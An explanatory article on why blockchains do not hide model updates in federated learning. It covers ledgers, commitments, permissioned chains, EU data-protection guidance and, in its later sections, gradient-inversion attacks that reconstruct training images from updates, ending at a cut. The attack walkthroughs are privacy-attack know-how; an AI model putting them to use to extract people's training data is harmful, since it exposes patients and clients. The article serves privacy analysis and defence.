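# Why a blockchain does not hide model updates in federated learning, and how noise, encryption and secret sharing are added to hide them

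## Federated learning, model updates and blockchains

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that many separate parties hold, without gathering the data in one place. The parties, or clients, may be phones, hospitals or companies. Each client trains the model on its own records and sends back only a model update, a list of numbers that describes how the model should change. In most systems, a central server combines the updates. Since 2018, researchers have also proposed designs in which clients post their updates to a blockchain, a record that many computers copy and check. The record is hard to falsify but does not by itself hide its contents, so some designs add random noise, encryption or secret sharing to hide individual updates.

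### One round of training

The models are mostly neural networks, large formulas whose output depends on adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights a little at a time to lower the loss, a measure of how wrong the model's predictions are. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google (2016) gave federated learning its name and its standard algorithms in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They wanted to train models on what people type and photograph on their phones. One of their test networks, which recognises handwritten digits, has 1,663,370 weights, so an update to it is a list of 1,663,370 numbers.

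A round begins when the server picks a random fraction of the clients and sends them the current weights. Each of these clients trains on its own data and returns an update. The server then averages the updates in a step called aggregation. Each client counts in proportion to the size of its data, so a hospital with 300 records counts three times as much as one with 100. The result of aggregation is the next shared model, and the process repeats until the model is good enough.

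What a client sends depends on how much work it does before reporting. In federated stochastic gradient descent (FedSGD) it does the minimum: it computes one gradient over its local data. A gradient has one entry for each weight, and the entry gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight rose. Moving the weights a small distance the opposite way lowers the loss. If wₜ stands for the weights in round t, gₖ for the gradient from client k, nₖ for that client's number of examples, n for the total number and η for the step size, the server computes

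wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η Σₖ (nₖ/n) gₖ

For example, one model weight starts at 0.50 and the step size is 0.1. The hospital with 100 records reports a gradient of 0.8, and the hospital with 300 records reports 0.4. The average gradient, weighted by record count, is 0.5, so the model weight moves to 0.45.

FedSGD needs many rounds, and phones upload slowly, so federated averaging (FedAvg) has each client take many steps locally before sending anything. The client splits its data into small batches, takes one gradient step per batch, and goes through its whole dataset several times. A client with 600 examples that uses batches of ten and makes five passes takes 300 steps. It sends the server its new weights, or equivalently the net change from its starting weights, and the server averages what the clients send. McMahan and colleagues found that this cut the number of communication rounds by a factor of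 10 to 100.

The difference matters to anyone trying to reconstruct the data from an update. A FedSGD client that sends new weights instead of a gradient hides nothing, because anyone with the old weights can subtract the new ones from them and divide by the step size to recover the gradient. The same calculation on a FedAvg update gives only the sum of 300 gradients, nearly all of them computed at intermediate weights that never left the client.

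McMahan and colleagues expected privacy to come partly from discarding model updates after use. The raw data stays on the device, and the updates, they wrote, "can (and should) be ephemeral", since the server has no use for them once it has applied them. Google's phone keyboard, Gboard, works on this principle. According to *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (2023), Google's service does not log individual updates or grant anyone access to them, and it averages them immediately inside an isolated system. These rules restrict who may see an update, but they put no mathematical limit on what it would reveal to someone who saw it. The survey *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) says the basic design offers practical privacy improvements but no formal guarantee.

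### What a blockchain is

A blockchain is a ledger that users can add entries to, but nobody can change an old entry without being detected. Many computers, called nodes, hold copies and check each addition, so no single organisation has to keep the master version. *Blockchain Technology Overview* (Yaga, Mell and colleagues, 2018), an introduction from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explains the idea in terms of a few well-understood parts.

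Each entry in a blockchain is a transaction, which records a payment in a cryptocurrency but can also carry other data, including a model update. The sender creates a digital signature for the transaction with a private key that only the sender holds. Anyone can use the matching public key to confirm which key-holder signed the transaction and that its contents have not changed since.

The other basic tool is the cryptographic hash function, which turns an input of almost any size into a short string called a digest. Nobody can feasibly recover an unpredictable input from its digest, or find two inputs with the same digest. Even a small change to the input produces a completely different digest. Under the common function SHA-256, for example, the digest of "1" begins 6b86b273 and the digest of "2" begins d4735e3a.

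Nodes group transactions into blocks. Each block has a header, which contains a digest of the block's own data and a digest of the previous block's header. If someone alters an old transaction, the block's data no longer matches the digest in its header. Correcting the header changes the header's own digest, which then no longer matches the one stored in the next block, and each further correction causes another mismatch until the end of the chain. Other nodes can detect a mismatch in a few seconds by recomputing the digests.

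Validators are the nodes that check transactions and publish new blocks. They may not trust one another, so they need a rule, called the consensus mechanism, for deciding whose block comes next. Under proof of work, which Bitcoin uses, validators are called miners. They try arbitrary numbers in the block header until its digest falls below a target value, and the first to succeed publishes the block. To change an earlier block, an attacker would have to redo that work faster than all the other miners combined. Under proof of stake, validators commit currency instead of computing power.

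Many blockchains also run smart contracts, which are programs stored on the ledger that execute when a transaction triggers them. In federated learning, a contract might register clients, collect their updates and pay them.

On a public (or permissionless) chain, anyone may read the ledger, submit transactions and compete to publish blocks. On a permissioned chain, only approved validators may publish blocks, and they can use faster methods such as voting. The operators may also restrict who can read the ledger. A group of hospitals or banks would normally choose a permissioned chain. In a workshop briefing, NIST (2026) describes data on permissioned chains as visible to network members, with finer controls available if the operators want them.

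Designers also choose where to store the data. Every full node stores the on-chain data, which is the data in the ledger. Large files would take up a lot of space on every node, so a designer may keep a file off-chain, for instance on an ordinary server, and record only its digest and a pointer to it in the ledger. Anyone who fetches the file can hash it and compare the result with the recorded digest to confirm that it is the original.

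### Why put updates on a ledger

The case for combining federated learning with a blockchain starts from the weaknesses of the central server. If the server breaks down, training stops, and if it malfunctions, every client receives a bad model. A dishonest server could also leave out some clients' updates or average them wrongly, and the clients would have trouble finding out. *Federated Learning in Practice* (2024), a review of how such systems have developed, acknowledges that current ones offer little means of verifying what the server computes. On a blockchain, many nodes can perform or repeat the aggregation. The signed record also serves as an audit trail, so if a model turns out to be faulty, the participants can establish who submitted which update and when.

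Wang and Hu (2021) add two problems with the clients in their survey, *Blockchain-based Federated Learning*. Some clients may submit false updates, which validators could filter out before aggregation. Others may not take part, since ordinary federated learning doesn't pay them for their computing time. Blockchains developed around payments and can reward contributors automatically.

These arguments concern reliability, honesty and pay, not who can read an update. Wang and Hu even count it as a merit that authorised clients can retrieve shared learning data from the ledger. Privacy is still often advertised as a benefit. *Privacy-Preserving in Blockchain-Based Federated Learning Systems* (Sameera, Arazzi and colleagues, 2024) presents the combination as a preferred way to secure participants' privacy, although much of the survey covers the extra techniques that designers add for that purpose.

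### BlockFL, an early design

Kim, Park and colleagues (2018), in *Blockchained On-Device Federated Learning*, proposed one of the first such systems, BlockFL. It does away with the server altogether. Devices train, miners maintain the ledger, and a round has seven steps:

1. Each device trains the current model on its own samples.
2. It uploads its update to a randomly selected miner, together with the time the computation took.
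3. The miners broadcast the updates to one another and check them. Each miner puts the updates that pass into a candidate block, until the block is full or a waiting time runs out.
4. The miners start proof of work on their candidate blocks.
5. The first to finish sends its block to the others, who add it to their copies of the ledger. If a second miner finishes at almost the same moment and the copies diverge, the round starts again.
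6. Each device downloads the new block from its miner.
7. Each device computes the weighted average of the updates in the block, which gives it the next shared model.

A device earns a reward in proportion to the number of samples it trained on, and a miner earns one in proportion to the samples of all the devices attached to it. This gives devices a motive to exaggerate their sample counts, so in step 3 miners compare the claimed number of samples with the reported computation time. Kim and colleagues suggest using a protected area of Intel processors to prevent false reports. The check does not establish whether an update improves the model.

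In simulations with ten devices, each holding between 10 and 50 samples, BlockFL reached almost the same accuracy as federated learning with a server. Kim and colleagues also simulated faulty miners by giving each one a 5% chance of distorting the updates it handled. A fault spoiled the shared model only for the devices attached to that miner, and later rounds could correct the error. Exchanging updates between miners and running proof of work added delay, and much of the paper is about choosing the block production rate that minimizes it.

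The simulated updates were only 5 kilobits each. An update to McMahan and colleagues' digit-recognition network, at four bytes per weight, would be more than 10,000 times as large, which is a strong practical reason to move updates off-chain. BlockFL stores them on-chain in plaintext, so a reader needs no key. They have to be readable for step 7 to work as described, because every device calculates the average itself from everyone's individual updates.

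Kim and colleagues did not regard this as a privacy problem. They wrote that "the raw data cannot be derived" from an update, but gave no argument for this. McMahan and colleagues, whose paper they cite, had already warned in a footnote that the gradient of a simple word-count model can reveal exactly which words a user has typed. The updates in BlockFL's own example may also reveal raw data. The model is a linear regression with squared error, so the gradient at any one sample is that sample's input values multiplied by a single number. The update, as Kim and colleagues write it out, includes the gradient at each of the device's samples.

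### Input privacy, output privacy and the possible readers

Two separate things can go wrong when people compute something jointly from private data, and a published average salary shows both. The Boston Women's Workforce Council uses payrolls from more than 100 employers to measure the wage gap in its region. The United Nations (2023) guide to privacy-enhancing technologies describes how the employers split their figures cryptographically between the council and Boston University, so that the council learns the averages and neither body sees any employer's payroll. This is called input privacy, which means that nobody learns more about an individual contribution than the published result implies.

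The result may still reveal a good deal about individuals. Suppose a firm with ten staff publishes an average salary of $50,000, and after one person joins it publishes $52,000. Anyone who knows the headcount can calculate that the newcomer earns $72,000 (11 × $52,000 − 10 × $50,000) without seeing the payroll. OpenDP's tutorial *Differencing Attack* illustrates this with Californian income records. Output privacy means that the published result reveals only a bounded amount about any one person or client.

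In federated learning, the inputs are the model updates and the output is the shared model. CDEI, a British government body working with NIST, makes the same distinction in *Privacy Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024). Plain FedAvg lacks input privacy even without a blockchain because the server receives each update separately, as NIST's *Protecting Model Updates in Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* explains.

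Putting plaintext updates on a ledger lets more parties read them. Another client can read them, possibly a competitor that joined the same project; in BlockFL, each client downloads them every round. A validator sees them before they enter a block, and may also know which device or network address each one came from. An outsider with a copy of the ledger can read them too. On a public chain, that can be anyone. On a permissioned chain, it might be a former member or someone who has broken into a node. All of these readers can be passive, either following the protocol or only reading what it produced, and the outsider may start years after training ended.

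## What a ledger guarantees and what it leaves readable

Kim and colleagues assumed that nobody could derive a device's raw data from its update. If they were right, it would hardly matter how many people read the ledger. The case against them has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A standard ledger guarantees integrity, order and availability. It does not guarantee confidentiality.
2. Validators check a submission by reading it.
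3. Clients therefore post their updates, or pass them round, in plaintext.
4. A readable update reveals training data.
5. So the ledger alone does not hide the training data.

The words "standard" and "alone" limit the claim. Designers can encrypt what they put on a ledger, and some have built ledgers that hide their contents. The conclusion is therefore that hiding model updates requires something beyond a standard ledger, not that blockchains and privacy are incompatible. Premises 1 to 3 are about blockchains, while the evidence for premise 4, which is about neural networks, comes from attempts to reconstruct training data.

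### Integrity without confidentiality

A record has integrity if nobody can change it without others noticing, and confidentiality if only authorised people can read it. It can have either property without the other. A printed newspaper is hard to falsify once thousands of people own a copy, but any of them can read it. A diary in a locked drawer is private, but its owner can rewrite it undetected.

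A blockchain's digests, signatures and consensus mechanism protect the integrity and order of its entries, and copying the ledger across nodes keeps it available when some of them fail. None of this limits who can read an entry, and every extra copy adds a possible reader. Encryption can hide an entry's contents, and it combines easily with a ledger because nodes hash an encrypted update the same way as a plaintext one.

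The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the privacy regulators of the EU's member states, makes the same distinction in its *Guidelines on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (final version, July 2026). The EDPB says that blockchains can offer strong technical guarantees of integrity and availability, and lists transparency to all participants among their intended properties. It points to added mechanisms, such as encryption, for keeping a transaction's contents confidential.

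Tertulino, Almeida and Alencar (2026), in *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records*, propose TBFL, a system that keeps fake participants out of a group of hospitals. Their security proof assumes that the ledger "provides integrity and eventual inclusion of valid transactions". The proof doesn't require the ledger to keep anything secret, and they exclude attacks that infer data from updates.

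### Why validators read what they check

A validator in a cryptocurrency usually checks the amount and the balance to confirm that the sender can afford a payment. With smart contracts, validators run the submitted transactions and compare the results, so they need the inputs. If a contract averages model updates, every validator that runs it needs every update. The EDPB points out that a newcomer also needs access to all the blocks to verify the whole history.

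Federated learning gives validators another reason to read the values in an update. A valid signature and the right number of entries do not show that the update is any good. A validator can check this by loading the values into the model and testing it on some examples, or by comparing them with the values in other clients' updates.

Calo and Lo (2026), in *Proof of Reasoning for Privacy Enhanced Federated Blockchain Learning at the Edge*, made a test of this kind the basis of their consensus mechanism. They designed it with hospital hardware in mind. Each participant has an encoder, which turns an image into a set of features, and a small classifier, which turns the features into a diagnosis. The participant posts the classifier's weights in a block, together with one encoded example κ, the classifier's output ŷ for that example, and the correct label y. Validators run the posted classifier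 Ω on κ and accept it if

|Ω(κ) − ŷ| < ε

where ε is a small tolerance. They then try each classifier on all the participants' examples and rank the classifiers before combining them. Nobody could run either test as described without the weights.

Calo and Lo write that models on a blockchain are publicly visible and therefore open to model inversion, in which an attacker works back from a model to its training data. To limit this, they keep the encoder off the chain and have it process only part of each image. They cut the image into patches and discard most of them at random, with 90% removal giving the best trade-off in their tests. They argue that an attacker could at most recover the remaining patches of the posted example.

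The encoding, rather than the blockchain, reduces what a reader of the ledger gets, and the classifier weights and the example's true label are still in plaintext. Calo and Lo's experiments measure accuracy, so their only support for the strength of the protection is their argument about missing patches. They also had to give up some protection to improve accuracy on small colour photographs. Four participants with separate encoders reached about 52% accuracy, and a set of changes that included averaging the encoders raised this to 55–56%. Calo and Lo call the averaging a compromise, because sharing the encoding network more fully would weaken its resistance to inversion. They did not need averaging for greyscale chest X-rays.

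Premise 2 describes ordinary practice, but cryptography offers ways around it. A validator can check a zero-knowledge proof about an update it cannot read, or add up encrypted updates without decrypting them. Unless a designer builds in such methods, premise 3 follows, and it applies to more than the data stored in the blocks. BlockFL's miners broadcast the updates to one another before they start proof of work, so they would have read every update even if the finished block contained only digests.

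### More readers and a permanent record

Suppose ten hospitals train a model through a central server, and only the server can read each hospital's update. If the hospitals replace the server with a ledger, run one node each and post their updates in plaintext, the other nine hospitals can also read each update. Someone who breaks into any one of the ten nodes obtains the updates of all ten hospitals. On a public chain, anyone can read them.

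The ledger also keeps updates readable after they have been used, whereas McMahan and colleagues wanted servers to discard them. After 100 rounds, the ten hospitals' ledger holds 1,000 updates, and a hospital that joins for round 101 copies them all. An attacker can study 100 successive updates from the same client instead of one, and can return to them when better reconstruction methods appear.

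Taking an update back is close to impossible. All the nodes would have to agree to rewrite or delete their copies, and the EDPB warns that even then some copies of the original block might survive. Calo and Lo suggest pruning old rounds to limit the chain's growth. This frees disk space on the node that does it, but other nodes can keep their copies.

### Signatures, encrypted connections and pseudonyms

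The cryptography in most blockchain systems does not necessarily keep their contents secret. Digital signatures, for example, leave a model update readable and tie it more firmly to its source.

Encrypted connections, such as those made with the TLS protocol behind secure websites, hide an update from someone who intercepts traffic between a client and a node. The node decrypts the update on arrival, so BlockFL's miners would learn as much from an update sent over an encrypted connection as from one sent unencrypted.

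A blockchain account is usually a pseudonymous address derived from a public key, so a reader who cannot connect the address to a person or company does not know whose update it is. This protection is fragile because a client that keeps one address links all its updates together. Anyone who identifies a client once, perhaps from its network address, can also attribute every earlier update from that account to the client. The EDPB therefore treats a public key as personal data if someone could use it, by reasonably likely means, to identify an individual.

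A client could switch to a new address each round, but its reputation, deposits and credentials would not automatically transfer. Some designs deliberately rule out pseudonyms. In TBFL, a body such as a licensing board vouches for each hospital's address, because the system has to verify that ten accounts belong to ten hospitals. Tertulino and colleagues also put their contracts on two public test networks, where anyone can look up each authorisation and each submission with its sender. A pseudonym hides only who sent an update, so if the update reveals a patient's scan, the scan is still exposed.

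### Permissioned chains

On a permissioned chain with restricted reading, outsiders cannot see the updates. For a group of hospitals, this is a substantial gain because it rules out the largest set of possible attackers. The members and whoever operates their nodes can still read every member's updates. Hospitals that compete for patients or research funding may worry most about fellow members reading theirs.

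The EDPB tells organisations to favour permissioned chains, mainly because they make it clearer who is responsible for what. It says that even on a non-public chain, organisations must limit members' access to what each specific purpose requires.

Hyperledger Fabric, an open-source framework for building permissioned chains, can restrict access further through private data collections, which let some members of a chain share data that the rest cannot see. The authorised members' nodes exchange the data directly and keep it in a separate database. The other nodes, including those that put transactions in order, receive only a digest. Fabric can also delete the data after a set number of blocks, leaving only the digest.

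A collection hides the updates from every member outside it. If five hospitals use one to share their updates, the other four can read each hospital's update. The hospitals could instead create a separate collection for each hospital, containing only that hospital and an aggregator. Only the aggregator could then read that hospital's update, as with an ordinary server.

### Swarm learning and claims of built-in privacy

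Some researchers regard controlled membership as a solution to the leakage of data from gradients. Madni, Umer and Foresti (2023), in *Blockchain-Based Swarm Learning for the Mitigation of Gradient Leakage in Federated Learning*, start from a real problem. The usual defences alter gradients before a client sends them, and the altered gradients produce a less accurate model. In their notation, a client with such a defence sends

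y = τ(M(x)) + ε

where M(x) is the gradient computed on data x, τ is a transformation that degrades it, and ε is added noise. Madni and colleagues remove both τ and ε, so their clients send the original gradient.

Madni and colleagues rely for protection on swarm learning, a framework first developed for clinical data, in which a smart contract registers and authenticates every node. Instead of a permanent server, a randomly selected "sentinel" node averages the gradients and broadcasts the result. They tested this with four nodes on two standard sets of small images, and report higher accuracy than several methods that use defences. They conclude that their approach is better for both data privacy and performance.

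The design by Madni and colleagues keeps the gradients from anyone outside the group, and no single server can permanently read them all. That may be enough for organisations that trust one another and fear only outsiders. But the attacks it is meant to prevent use the gradient itself, and a member who receives the original gradient has the same information the old server had. Authentication identifies that member but doesn't control what they do with the gradient. If the group draws a sentinel at random for each round, any given node among the four has a 94% chance of being chosen, and so of seeing the others' gradients, at least once in ten rounds (1 − 0.75¹⁰).

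The paper's evidence does not settle the privacy question either. Its evaluation metric is accuracy, which should rise when clients stop adding noise. To measure leakage, someone would have to try to reconstruct the images from the gradients a sentinel receives.

Review articles make broader claims. Jafarigol, Trafalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Machine Learning Models for Federated Learning*, credit blockchain with "inherent privacy protection capabilities" that let participants keep control of their data. The next item in their list is that all transactions and updates are transparent and traceable. Participants in federated learning keep their raw data whether the system uses a blockchain or an ordinary server. Wang and Hu list anonymity among the properties of blockchains, but explain that on-chain data is public and that users can keep private information secret by encrypting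 it.

### Files kept off-chain

Many designs record only digests of the updates on the ledger. Someone with only a copy of the ledger then cannot read the updates. Whether they can fetch them depends on where the files are stored.

The InterPlanetary File System (IPFS), a peer-to-peer file-sharing network, is a common choice for storing updates outside the ledger. It derives each file's address from a digest of the file's contents. The public network has no access control, so if a client uploads an unencrypted update and records its address on a public ledger, anyone who reads the ledger can request the file. Computers that have fetched the file may also keep and serve copies, so the client cannot be sure of deleting it. A private server that gave the update only to authorised users would hide it from everyone else, with or without a blockchain.

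In *AuditFL* (Balla and Lalis, 2026), unlike in Calo and Lo's design, the validators never see a model. A client locks a deposit to reserve a place in the round, trains, uploads its update to an off-chain store and publishes the update's SHA-256 identifier on the ledger. At the deadline, a coordinator fetches the updates, discards malformed ones, scores and averages the rest, and records the new model's identifier. The validators check signatures, deadlines, deposits and the format of the identifiers, so premise 2 is false for them.

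The coordinator has to read the updates to average them. Auditors have to read them too, because AuditFL is meant to let others catch a dishonest coordinator. To replay a round, an auditor fetches every update the coordinator included, repeats the averaging and checks whether the digest of the result matches the one on the ledger. The store therefore has to keep the individual updates and serve them to whoever audits. In Balla and Lalis's largest test, 200 clients left 2,400 updates in the store after 12 rounds.

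Balla and Lalis say plainly that updates may leak information, and suggest adding secure aggregation or differential privacy. Secure aggregation would not fit all of their design unchanged. Their example of a reward rule gives update j the score

sⱼ = max(0, Δⱼ) wⱼ

where Δⱼ is the amount by which the update improves the model on the coordinator's test data, and wⱼ is a capped measure of how many samples the client used. A coordinator who sees only the sum of the updates cannot calculate Δⱼ for any one of them.

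### Plain hashes and blinded commitments

A digest on the ledger can reveal information about a file even if the file itself is inaccessible. If the file's contents are predictable, anyone can hash a guess and compare the result with the digest. For example, a reader who sees a digest beginning 6b86b273 and knows the input is a single digit needs at most ten guesses to find that it is "1".

Model updates are far less predictable than single digits. The network that Tertulino and colleagues trained has 4,225 weights, and nobody could guess them all directly. An attacker would instead guess the training data and calculate the update from it. Suppose a client computes one FedSGD gradient on 100 records and posts a plain hash of the gradient. An attacker who knows the current model and 99 of the records, and has narrowed the last one to 1,000 possibilities, can calculate and hash the gradient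 for each possibility. A hash that matches the posted one identifies the missing record.

The attack is difficult in practice because the calculated update must match the original down to the last bit. A different processor may round some numbers differently, and many training methods involve random choices. TBFL's clients, for example, use dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, so an attacker would also have to know or guess the random numbers. A plain hash can also reveal information without the attacker having to reproduce an update. Two identical updates have identical digests, so anyone who reads the ledger can see that two accounts submitted the same update. If an update leaks years later, its digest on the ledger proves that the leaked file is genuine and shows which account submitted it.

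A blinded commitment prevents the guessing. The client chooses a long random string r, keeps it secret, and posts

c = H(r ‖ u)

where u is the update, H is the hash function and ‖ means that the client joins the two strings together. An attacker who guesses u correctly still cannot confirm the guess without r. If r is 256 random bits, there are 2²⁵⁶ possible values to try. The client can later reveal u and r to show that it committed to that update and no other. Some commitment schemes are perfectly hiding, which means that every possible update is consistent with the posted value for some choice of r, so even unlimited computing power would not help.

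Fabric's digests are open to guessing in the same way, and its documentation recommends adding a random value to predictable private data. The EDPB likewise says that unsalted or unkeyed hashes are generally not enough to protect personal data on a public chain. (A salted hash includes a random string such as r, and a keyed hash uses a secret key.)

TBFL posts plain SHA-256 digests. Blinding them would hide the updates better from readers of the ledger, but not from the aggregator, which receives each hospital's update through a separate channel. Tertulino and colleagues observe that the confidentiality of the model parameters "does not depend on the ledger". In TBFL it depends on the aggregator and the channel, as in ordinary federated learning.

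### Recording only the aggregate

A system can also keep the updates out of the ledger and record only the new shared model after each round. Ledger readers then never see an individual update, but whoever averages the updates still does, unless the clients use a protocol that reveals only the sum. The other nodes also lose the ability to repeat the calculation, which was one of the main reasons for replacing the server.

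Nor does an average always conceal its parts. If only two clients take part in a round, either can subtract its own update from the total and obtain the other's. An append-only record creates a further risk when someone corrects an entry. Suppose a coordinator records A, the average of nine hospitals' updates, and then a tenth arrives late, so the coordinator recalculates the average and records it as A′. If the hospitals have equal weight, anyone can compute the tenth hospital's update as

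10A′ − 9A

The same subtraction reveals a new employee's salary when a company publishes its average salary before and after the hire. An ordinary server could overwrite the first average before many people saw it, but the ledger keeps both.

### Confidential ledgers

Some blockchains do hide their contents, and they would be the most direct counterexample to the argument. Microsoft's open-source Confidential Consortium Framework (CCF), for example, is used to run a ledger shared by organisations that do not fully trust one another. Its nodes run inside trusted execution environments, areas of a processor that keep a program's memory encrypted and separate from the rest of the machine. Before a new node joins, the existing nodes check a report, signed by the new node's processor, that identifies the code the node is running.

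Developers choose which data in a CCF application is public or private. The nodes encrypt private data before writing it to the ledger, with keys they share only inside the protected environments. Anyone who runs one of the machines or copies the ledger from its disk gets ciphertext. The program inside the protected environments can work with the plaintext, so it could check and average model updates without showing them to the operators. Clients see what the program's access rules allow.

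CCF hides updates from the operators because its designers added encryption and isolated hardware. Without those additions, operators could read the updates on the same replicated ledger. CCF also exposes its users to new risks. They have to trust the processor's manufacturer, and researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from trusted execution environments by measuring signals such as timing and memory access. The organisations that govern the ledger can vote to install different code, including code that releases more data. CCF is consistent with premise 1, which concerns standard ledgers. It also shows that premise 2 can hold without exposing an update to any person, because the validators' software reads the update but their operators can't.

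### Permanence and data-protection law

A permanent record also creates a legal problem in the EU, where the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right, in many circumstances, to have an organisation erase their personal data, which it defines as information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Whether a model update counts as personal data depends largely on premise 4. If someone could reconstruct a patient's record from the update, a hospital would find it hard to argue that the update is anonymous.

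The EDPB (2025) adopted the first version of its blockchain guidelines in April 2025 and then opened it to public comment. In the final version, the EDPB strongly discourages storing personal data on a blockchain in plain text and says that organisations cannot use technical impossibility as an excuse for not complying with the GDPR. Organisations that did not plan for erasure may have to delete the whole chain.

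The guidelines discuss three ways to make data on a chain unreadable later:

- **Encryption.** An organisation can delete the decryption key. The ciphertext then remains unintelligible until someone breaks the algorithm, provided that nobody had already obtained the key. Until then it is still personal data, and the EDPB warns that even excellent encryption will become obsolete if the chain lasts indefinitely.
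- **Keyed or salted hashes.** Once the organisation deletes the secret key or salt, nobody should be able to link the hash to the original data. The EDPB considers the hash personal data as well.
- **Commitments.** With a perfectly hiding scheme, the value on the chain becomes useless after the organisation deletes the original data and the secret blinding value. Nobody can recover the data or even recognise it.

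The EDPB's advice on hashes is not entirely consistent. It says a keyed hash is among the better forms for personal data that has to go on a chain. But in its discussion of erasure, it advises against putting clear, encrypted or hashed personal data on a chain at all. A cautious reading is that organisations should keep personal data off the chain if they can, and otherwise post only something that becomes meaningless when they delete the matching off-chain data.

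Federated learning designs differ on that test. BlockFL puts the update itself in the block, so deleting off-chain data would not help. In TBFL, the hospital and the aggregator can delete their copies of an update, but its plain digest stays on the ledger. Because the digest has no secret salt that could be destroyed, anyone who kept the update or can reproduce it can still match it to the digest. An operator of AuditFL could remove updates from the store, but auditors could then no longer replay those rounds. The retention rules also apply to account identifiers, since the address of someone's phone may identify a person, while a hospital's address identifies an institution.

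Some respondents to the consultation asked the EDPB to recognise particular cryptographic methods as fully compliant. In its report on the responses, the EDPB (2026) classed these requests among misinterpretations of the guidelines. It did add a reference to zero-knowledge proofs and other privacy-enhancing technologies as possible complementary measures that organisations should first test and validate carefully.

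## What a readable update reveals about the training data

If a client takes one gradient step on one example, anyone who reads the update can often recover the example exactly with a single division. Recovering examples from a larger batch takes a more elaborate attack, and long local training defeats most of the attacks that researchers have tried on images.

### Recovering one example by division

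A neural network consists of layers of small units called neurons. In a fully connected layer, each neuron receives all the layer's inputs x, multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and adds one more adjustable number, the bias b:

z = w · x + b

The loss depends on this neuron's weights and bias only through z. Let c be the rate at which the loss rises as z rises. Raising a weight changes z in proportion to that weight's input, and raising the bias changes z one for one. The chain rule therefore gives

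∂L/∂w = c x  and  ∂L/∂b = c

The client's update contains both gradients. Dividing the first by the second cancels c and leaves x, which in the first layer is the client's raw data.

For example, if an image has two pixels of brightness 0.6 and 0.2, and c = −0.5, the weight gradients are (−0.3, −0.1) and the bias gradient is −0.5. Dividing each weight gradient by the bias gradient recovers the pixel values, 0.6 and 0.2.

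A client that posts its weight change instead of the gradient is no better protected. With a step size of 0.1, the weights change by (0.03, 0.01) and the bias by 0.05. Dividing the weight changes by the bias change still gives (0.6, 0.2), because the step size multiplies both and cancels. A reader doesn't need to know the step size, provided the client used plain gradient descent, which scales every entry equally.

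Many networks pass z through a function called ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. If z is negative for an example, the neuron is inactive, c is zero, and the attacker cannot divide by it. But the attacker needs only one active neuron, and a layer may have 1,000 neurons. Kim and colleagues' statement that nobody can derive raw data from an update therefore does not hold in general.

### Batches mix the examples

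Clients usually train on a batch of examples, so each neuron's gradient combines contributions from all the examples that activate it. *No More Guessing* (Diana, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows that dividing the neuron's weight gradient by its bias gradient gives a weighted combination of those examples.

Suppose the batch also contains a second image, (0.1, 0.9), with c = 0.3 at the same neuron. The two contributions add up to weight gradients of (−0.27, 0.17) and a bias gradient of −0.2. Their ratio is (1.35, −0.85). This matches neither image, and if brightness runs from 0 to 1 it isn't a possible image at all. (FedSGD averages the contributions instead of adding them, but the batch size cancels just as the step size did.)

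### Matching gradients by trial and error

The first attacks on batches approximated the training data step by step instead of solving for it with algebra. *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (Zhu, Liu and Han, 2019) introduced the method. The attacker starts with random noise in place of the images and labels, calculates the gradient the noise would produce on the current model, and adjusts the noise to bring that gradient closer to the client's. After many adjustments, the noise may resemble the training data.

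Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning*, write the attacker's task as minimising

D(g*, ∇L(x, y)) + λ ω(x)

over the guessed data x and labels y. Here g* is the client's gradient, D measures how far apart two gradients are, ω(x) is a penalty for implausible data, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The 2019 attack used no penalty. Hatamizadeh, Yin and colleagues (2022), in *Do Gradient Inversion Attacks Make Federated Learning Unsafe?*, note that it worked only on images of 32 × 32 or 64 × 64 pixels and needed a computationally expensive optimiser. Geiping and colleagues improved on it in 2020 by comparing the directions of the gradients and penalising abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. They recovered high-resolution images from small batches.

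Gradient matching gives approximate results, which get worse as batches and images get larger. The attacker also cannot be sure when it has worked. People can usually tell a photograph from a smear of colour, but a wrongly reconstructed row of a table can look as plausible as a correct one, as Diana and colleagues point out.

### Unmixing a batch exactly

Dimitrov, Baader and colleagues returned to the algebra in *SPEAR* (2024), the first attack to recover whole batches exactly without tampering with the model. Suppose a client trains on 20 images, and the first layer has 200 neurons. The layer's weight gradients form a table with 200 rows, one per neuron, and every row is a mixture of the same 20 images. If G is the table, X holds the images and C holds the value of c for each neuron and image, then

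G = C Xᵀ

Standard linear algebra can split G into two factors of this shape. It also reveals the batch size, because 20 linearly independent images give a table of rank 20. But infinitely many pairs of factors multiply to G, and nearly all of them contain mixtures of the images instead of the images themselves.

The attacker can recognise the right pair of factors by the zeros that ReLU produces. In a freshly initialised network, each neuron is inactive for about half of the images, so about half the entries of C are exactly zero. A wrong pair mixes the columns of C, and most of the zeros disappear.

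To find the columns of C one by one, the attacker picks 19 neurons at random. If one image activates none of them, a short calculation on their rows gives that image's column, up to scale. Otherwise, the result is a blend of columns, which the attacker recognises because it has too few zeros, and discards. After finding all 20 columns, the attacker uses the bias gradients to set their scale and then calculates the images.

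The drawback is that the attack needs many random draws, because each succeeds with a probability of roughly b/2^(b−1) for a batch of b images, or about one in 26,000 for 20 images and one in 350,000 for 24. With a layer of 200 neurons, *SPEAR* exactly recovered 99% of 20-image batches in under three minutes each, even when the images measured 720 × 720 pixels. At 24 images the success rate dropped to 63%, because the search ran out of attempts more often.

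A rough reconstruction from gradient matching can guide the choice of neurons. In a small trial that used this guidance, the attack exactly recovered six out of ten batches of 100 images. In the other four it found more than 97 of the 100 columns of C, but exact recovery requires all of them. Bakarsky, Dimitrov and colleagues then improved the search itself in *SPEAR++* (2025). According to Diana and colleagues, attacks of this kind work on batches of up to 200 examples, provided that the batch is smaller than the number of values in each example, which protects many tables with few columns.

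### Peeling off one example at a time

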